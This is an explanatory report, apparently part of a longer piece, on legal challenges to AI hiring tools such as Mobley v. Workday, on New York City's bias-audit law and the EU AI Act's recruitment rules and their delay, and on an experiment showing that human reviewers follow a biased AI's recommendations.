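A defendant can dispute any of these points. In a race or sex case, it can also argue that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they show that the defendant refused to adopt a less harmful alternative that would work as well. Age cases are easier to defend, because the defendant only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

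These defences are harder to apply to a vendor with thousands of customers. A skill may be essential for one customer's jobs and irrelevant to another's, so the same tool might be justified for only some positions.

The age claim could also fail because the plaintiffs were job applicants. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagrees. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still raise the question on a later appeal, and might then defeat the age claim even if the applicants had proved a disparity.

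### More than 15,000 applicants

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the group covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday from September 24, 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that:

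- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application
- the result was not a recommendation to hire
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

The lawsuit is a collective action, which people must choose to join. Workday objected that employers used its features differently and that applicants had different qualifications. It also said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so notices could go to hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin answered that the applicants all shared one central question, whether the AI had a disparate impact on older applicants, and that a large number of possible victims was no reason to leave them uninformed.

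Even unqualified applicants can join the lawsuit. Lin reasoned that a biased screener harms people by making them compete on unequal terms, whether or not they would have got the job. That harm is enough for them to ask the court to stop the practice, but their qualifications may matter when the court decides who should receive money.

In July 2025 Lin added applicants scored by HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, to the group, and in December she approved a plan for notifying people (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The 2025 certification was preliminary, so Lin can still break up the group if the evidence shows its members have too little in common.

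### California law reaches applicants elsewhere

In November 2025 Mobley also asked to expand the case by adding three plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination, and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the state law did not protect people outside California who were applying for jobs outside the state.

Lin rejected this argument on June 22, 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday did not dispute that it builds and operates the tools in California, HR Dive reports. Lin also held that the state law makes Workday directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

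An applicant in Ohio might therefore be able to use California law against a California vendor. This gives the plaintiffs another legal basis for their claims if federal courts narrow disparate-impact law, but it would not help against a vendor that builds and runs its tools in another state.

The June ruling also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleges that the tools can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. The experiment by Wang, Shen and Thaler does not test this, because its résumés stated a disability outright. Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff had added it without permission. Lin did not decide whether the claim had merit.

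### Workday's defence

Workday says the claims are false and that its tools make no hiring decisions. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes a company statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Workday also says it tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups.

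Ignoring protected traits is a good defense against a claim of intentional discrimination, but not against one of disparate impact. Pymetrics did not give its models applicants' race either, and Bommasani and colleagues still found large gaps for some positions. If Workday's tools do measure real qualifications, that would help the company show that the tools are job-related.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday filed its opposition and asked to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of both filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software.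 It says each customer chooses which features to turn on, and the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to examine each job separately to decide whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.

Workday also says that, for most of the people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and its customers had to hand over does not include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday describes the record correctly, these gaps are serious, because the case is about whether software caused an age disparity.

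Workday also makes a less convincing argument, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs fail, so a bias could be hard to see in individual accounts. Suppose employers without the feature advance 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones, while employers with it advance 10% and 6%. Older applicants would fail 91% of the time without the feature and 94% with it, which would feel much the same to them. The impact ratio, however, would be 0.9 without the feature and 0.6 with it.

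Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. In January 2026 she questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a class action and said evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360.

### What the tools do

The dispute now concerns three features. The best documented is Candidate Skills Match, which Workday described in answers to the plaintiffs' questions. It extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and shows the employer a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also show that a score is pending or that it could not score the application. This is close to pointwise ranking. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data.

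In its published rulings, the court calls the technology "artificial intelligence" without naming a type of model. A language model could extract and compare skills, but so could older software. The age claim goes back to September 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so some of the scores may have come from a different system than the one Workday uses now.

Mobley also alleges in the complaint that Workday connects employers to Pymetrics tests. Workday told the court that its Assessment Connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. The study by Bommasani and colleagues therefore cannot show that Workday's own features are biased, although some of Mobley's applications may have involved similar games.

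### Federal enforcement and private suits

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in a 2024 brief. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). The commission is therefore less likely to investigate or sue over a ranker that unintentionally harms one group, but it can still pursue intentional discrimination.

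The order had a limited effect in court. Even before it, the commission had never sued an employer over the use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). A 2023 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which many media reports called the first of its kind, involved software that asked for applicants' dates of birth and automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men above a set age. By Lin's reasoning, a simple rule like this would make the employer liable but not the software's maker.

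Seyfarth Shaw points out that an executive order cannot repeal a law and that private applicants can still sue over disparate impact. State and local laws also remain in force. In March 2026, almost a year after the order, Lin let the disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026)). But private plaintiffs must pay for experts and lengthy disputes over data, which a government investigation might have covered.

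Claims Journal reports that few such suits exist, partly because many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI. A suit against Eightfold, the maker of Match Score, addresses this problem more directly. Job applicants argue that its assessments fall under credit-reporting law, which gives people the right to see and dispute reports that outside companies compile about them for employers. If they are right, an applicant could ask to see a score and correct mistakes without proving discrimination.

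### The evidence that could decide the case

The plaintiffs need to know whom the tools scored. Workday told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in 2025 that it can see which customers have turned on AI features and, if a customer consents, can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. The court suggested estimating applicants' ages from graduation dates or work history. This would misclassify some people, such as those who finished college in their forties, and miss others who leave out dates to hide their age.

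An expert could then compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications for the same jobs. A gap in scores would not be enough to show that the tools hurt older applicants, because recruiters may have ignored the scores. A useful test would follow employers before and after they turned on a feature. If older applicants' chances fell relative to younger applicants', but did not at similar employers without the feature, that would be good evidence that the feature caused the change. Workday could use the same comparison to show that its tools made no difference.

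The plaintiffs will have to do this without Workday's internal bias tests. In June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data from those tests, according to Law360. Workday has published an analysis of Spotlight that the consulting firm Secretariat did at its request. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* says that the analysis covers only Workday's own hiring and that results may differ at other employers.

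Name-swap audits of GPT, Claude or Gemini cannot fill these gaps, because they test different software with different instructions. A disparate-impact claim also concerns what happened to real applicants, whose work histories differ. A name-swap test of Workday's own tools would be more relevant, because it could show whether signals of race affect a score. Most names reveal little about age, so a test for the age claim would need to change graduation dates instead. Neither test could show how many people had lost an interview.

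## Audit and oversight rules in New York City and the European Union

New York City and the European Union have written rules for hiring tools that apply before anyone sues. In a lawsuit like Mobley's, by contrast, applicants have to find the evidence themselves after they have been rejected. New York City has required yearly bias audits since 2023, but few employers have published one. The EU's rules go much further, but in 2026 legislators postponed them to December 2027. Both systems rely partly on people to check what the software recommends, but in a 2025 experiment, people mostly copied the software's bias.

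### What New York's law requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to predict how well a candidate fits a job or to sort candidates into classes. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A language-model ranker that scores applicants clearly meets the first condition, but most of the difficulty concerns the second.

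The law covers both screening and the final choice, but only for people who have applied for a specific position. An employer that uses a ranker to search a résumé bank, or to decide whom to invite to apply, does not need an audit. LinkedIn's people search would therefore usually fall outside the law, even though the people it ranks low may never hear about the job.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined ratios can reveal a penalty for Black men that separate ratios would hide. But the law does not require figures for age or disability, so an audit could miss the disability penalty found in aligned models and the kind of harm to older applicants that Mobley alleges. The auditor can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

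For a tool that gives scores, New York City's rules require auditors to count how many people in each group score above the median. This count can miss a large gap between groups near the top of the list. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply, and 510 of the white applicants and 490 of the Black applicants score above the median. The published impact ratio is 490 / 510, or 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 65 of them are white and 35 are Black, the impact ratio for interviews is 35 / 65, or 0.54.

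The audit normally uses data on real applicants, and the auditor is not allowed to guess anyone's race or sex. Several employers can pool their data even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this can hide gaps at particular positions. If there is too little data, the auditor can use test data instead, but the agency has set no standards for it.

The employer must publish the impact ratios and the number of applicants in each group on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to request an accommodation that other laws require. The law does not give every applicant a right to a human review.

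The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says an employer does not have to stop using a tool whose audit suggests a disparate impact, though other discrimination laws still apply. The tool's vendor has no duty to arrange an audit, even though Judge Lin's rulings suggest that it could be liable for discrimination.

### How employers can avoid the audit

The city's rules say that a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in only three situations:

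- the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone
- the employer gives the score or ranking more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including a person's decision.

New York City's law doesn't require an audit if an employer says its recruiters give the score no more weight than any other factor. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law, points out that two companies can use the same model and have different duties because they describe their hiring process differently. Most employers could probably describe theirs in a way that avoids the law, because few hiring managers say they let AI advance or reject people with limited human review.

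An employer's claim that it does not rely on an AI's ranking alone may be honest and still misleading. A recruiter might carefully read the top 50 of 2,000 ranked applications and ignore the AI's scores when choosing among them. But the ranking alone ruled out the other 1,950 applicants, so for them the employer arguably does rely on it alone. The employer makes that legal judgement itself, and an outsider has no easy way to challenge it.

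### Few published audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checks, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising New York jobs at the time, 14 had published an audit.

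These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The students did not apply for the jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, and retail or warehouse employers may behave differently.

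The published impact ratios are a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are in general. Only nine of the 386 were below 0.8, but employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the city had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

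Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500, but the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, job advert or applicant. A discrimination case could cost a large employer far more, so an employer with a bad audit might prefer to risk the fine.

That risk has been small. The agency relied on complaints, and its then commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that it had received few (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed.

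A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants who get no notice may not know there is anything to complain about. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The complaints system was also faulty. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

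The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It also has more money and staff, a new data-analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency asks. But the law firm describes Levine's early priorities mainly in terms of prices, subscriptions and algorithms, so hiring tools may not come first. More inspectors would also not solve the problem of scope, because an employer could still say that its recruiters make the decisions.

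### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' opinions on workplace questions, notes that the act classes systems for recruiting, filtering and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, also includes targeted job adverts, so the act covers some tools that New York's rules leave out because they are used before anyone has applied.

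Employers also can't avoid the EU's AI Act as easily as New York City's law by saying that people make the decisions. Article 6 exempts systems that do not pose a significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which EU law defines as automatically evaluating personal aspects such as performance at work. A model that ranks candidates by their likely fit almost certainly profiles them, even if a recruiter reads every résumé afterwards.

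Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Before selling a recruitment tool, the provider must:

- identify the risks to people's rights and reduce them
- examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination
- document how the system works and make it keep logs
- write instructions that explain its limits and accuracy
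- design it so that a person can understand, override and stop it.

Under the EU rules, the provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own system, declares that it meets the requirements, and registers it in an EU database. Unlike New York City, the EU does not require an outside auditor or published impact ratios for these tools. The EU approach could still do more good because the provider can change the model, while a New York employer may only have leased it.

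Article 26 covers the employer, which the act calls the deployer. The employer must follow the instructions, make sure the data it controls is relevant, watch for problems, and keep the logs for at least six months. People with the training and authority to intervene must oversee the system. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by such a decision ask for an explanation of the system's role. Fines for breaking most of these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

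An employer that writes its own screening prompt for a general chat model may also take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, whoever changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The act addresses, at least on paper, a problem that the Workday rulings leave open. A small company that pastes CVs into a chatbot may not realize that it has become responsible for the kind of testing a software company would do.

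### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU amended the act and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the June vote, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by the new date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The effect of this exemption will depend largely on what counts as a substantial modification. In the mock shop, a routine update of Gemini changed which brands sold best. If a vendor can replace the language model inside its ranker without triggering the rules, a product launched in 2027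 could avoid them for years, even if its behaviour changed completely.

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and other support were not ready. Standards matter because the act requires providers to look for bias but does not specify which test to use or how large a gap is acceptable. These questions are hard to settle because the results of hiring audits change with the form of the question and the details in the prompt. A provider that had to comply in August 2026 might have paid for a test that revealed little, or chosen the one that made its product look best. Extra time does not guarantee that a law will work. New York City delayed its law twice and went through two rounds of rule-making, yet few employers published an audit. But New York's main problem was determining who had to do an audit, which the EU has largely settled.

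The argument against the delay is that companies already use these tools, so employers can reject people for another 16 months without the checks that legislators decided were necessary in 2024. The exemption for older systems rewards companies that sell early. The delay also covers duties that need no technical standard for measuring bias, such as telling candidates that software ranked them. Postponing this notice is harder to defend than postponing the testing rules, because applicants who do not know about the ranking can hardly use the rights they already have.

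EU discrimination law applies to employers whatever software they use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person. This restriction may apply even when a recruiter makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could extend to a vendor whose scores largely determine who gets an interview.

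The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. Calculating an impact ratio by race requires knowing applicants' race, but the GDPR generally forbids companies to process such sensitive data. The original act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed the data to find and correct bias. According to Orrick, the amendment extends this exception beyond those providers, and the European Parliament's summary says it also covers systems that are not high-risk. An employer could therefore check its own results instead of relying on the vendor's.

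The conditions are strict. A company must show that it needs the data, consider synthetic or non-sensitive data first, limit who can see it and delete it on time. These conditions favour name-swap tests, which need no personal data. A company that wants to know what happened to its real applicants will have to explain why such a test is not enough. The amendment also does not require anyone to look for bias.

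### Rules in US states

Other US rules vary by state. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would require employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. In August 2025 its legislators postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, to allow time to rewrite the law, so the 2024 text may not reflect what employers must do now. California has explicitly applied its employment discrimination rules to automated systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many California businesses to give notice when such a system makes hiring decisions without meaningful human involvement. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the resulting rules as increasingly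 complex for employers. Illinois has required notice and banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Do people correct a biased ranking?

Employers have fewer obligations under California's privacy rules and New York's law if a person is involved in the decision, and the EU requires a person to oversee the system. These rules make sense only if people notice and overrule bad recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 575 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants, and asked them to choose candidates for 16 jobs. Of these participants, 528 provided usable data. Half the jobs were well-paid and high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

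In each round, a participant saw five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were men of another race (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment) with equally good work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. Names and membership of student or cultural associations signalled each candidate's race.

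Participants did the first round without help. In the other three, which came in random order, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI. One set of recommendations was balanced, one was moderately biased, and one included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers had three real embedding models rank résumés, using the method from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study, and copied the rates at which the models favoured white candidates. A version with the opposite bias reversed those rates.

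The table shows how often participants chose two white candidates and one other, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

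Without AI, participants had no clear racial preference. With a moderately biased AI, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and the participants did so 75% of the time. They resisted a little when the bias was extreme, but went along with it in at least 85% of cases. They followed the AI as readily when it was biased against white candidates as when it favoured them.

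The experiment's relevance to the law is limited because the four suitable candidates were about equally qualified. Participants who followed the AI were not passing over a better candidate, and a person who wants to save time may reasonably accept a suggestion in a tie. The results show that human review does little to correct a bias among near-equals, but not that recruiters would accept a clearly worse candidate on an AI's recommendation. Still, shortlist decisions are often close, and names made the most difference in close decisions when language models were tested.

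Participants saw each kind of bias only once. A recruiter who used the same tool for months might notice that it rarely recommended Black applicants, or might come to trust it more. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although the researchers found no sign that people with hiring experience behaved differently. The researchers dropped the 15% of rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, and later dropped others because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 rounds. Earlier findings conflict on whether people reduce an AI's bias or make it worse, and one experiment is not enough to resolve the conflict.

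In one respect the test was easier than real work, because participants saw all five résumés, including those the AI had not recommended.

### What might make reviewers more careful

To test a possible remedy, the study had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person pairs, for example, white or Black faces with words about high or low status. Companies use similar exercises in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes, such as Black or Hispanic men for high-status jobs.

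This is weak evidence for a remedy. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The shift did not clearly depend on what the AI had recommended, so the test may have changed which candidates people favoured without making them better at spotting a biased AI. If the AI was biased towards Black candidates, the same shift could add to the bias.

Even participants who said afterwards that the AI's advice was poor largely followed it. For high-status jobs, they were 45% less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when they had no AI. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when an extreme bias matched racial stereotypes, but changed them by 49% on average when it went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues describe this part of the analysis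 as exploratory, and the results may not hold in another sample.

Whether New York's law applies to a hiring tool depends on how much weight an employer gives to its scores. If recruiters follow advice that they consider unimportant, an employer can sincerely report that they give the scores little weight and be wrong. A better test would compare recruiters' decisions with the scores. If recruiters almost never advance anyone the tool ranks low, the tool is determining who advances, whatever the company's policy says.

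The EU act comes closer to recognising the problem. Article 14 requires providers to design their systems so that overseers can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, but awareness may not be enough. In an article on the experiment, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue that regulation has neglected how biased advice undermines the reviewer's own judgement, and they call for more impact assessments. An employer could also have recruiters assess some candidates before seeing any recommendation, then compare the two sets of choices. The experiment did not test this as a remedy, but its first round shows that people can choose evenly without AI recommendations.

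### Product rankings fall under consumer law

Companies do not have to audit shopping assistants for bias against Vietnamese shoes or small kettle makers. Discrimination law protects people, not brands, and the EU AI Act does not list product recommendations as a high-risk use. The rules for product rankings come mainly from consumer and platform law, and most require companies to explain their rankings rather than make them fair.

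The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, as amended in 2019, covers websites where shoppers search among products from different sellers. These sites must tell shoppers which main factors determine the order of the results, how much each factor matters, and whether a seller has paid for a higher place. A separate 2019 regulation required platforms to give their business users a similar explanation, and required marketplaces to describe any better treatment of their own products. The European Commission proposed repealing that regulation in November 2025.

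The Digital Services Act adds duties for online platforms that recommend or rank content, including products. Under Article 27, a platform's terms and conditions must explain in plain language the main factors that determine its recommendations or rankings, and any options users have to change those factors. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one recommendation or ranking option that does not rely on profiling the user. They must also assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to consumer protection and to the right not to suffer discrimination.

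One EU law, the Digital Markets Act, regulates the ranking itself. It bars a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products above similar ones from other sellers, and requires them to rank on fair and non-discriminatory terms. A gatekeeper that put an endorsement like "Overall Pick" on its own brand to attract AI shoppers might break this rule. A smaller shop that did the same would face fewer restrictions.

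These laws fit AI shopping agents poorly. A marketplace can truthfully say that it ranks by price, ratings and relevance, but an agent's developer may not know that its model favours the third item in a list, so it cannot disclose this as a main factor. The agent may also come from a different company than the shop. Many of the duties apply only to services that count as online platforms or search engines, and an assistant that names three kettles from its training data may be neither. An exporter whose brand never appears would first have to find out which law covers the assistant, and even then might get only a description of how the ranking is supposed to work.

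Orrick reports that the 2026 amendment will centralise enforcement of the AI Act for the largest services, putting the EU's AI Office in charge of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The office can demand information and carry out inspections, but it cannot apply the recruitment rules to product rankings. In New York, the agency that enforces the hiring law also enforces the city's ban on deceptive trade practices. That ban could apply to an assistant that hid paid placements, but probably not to one that simply preferred famous brands.
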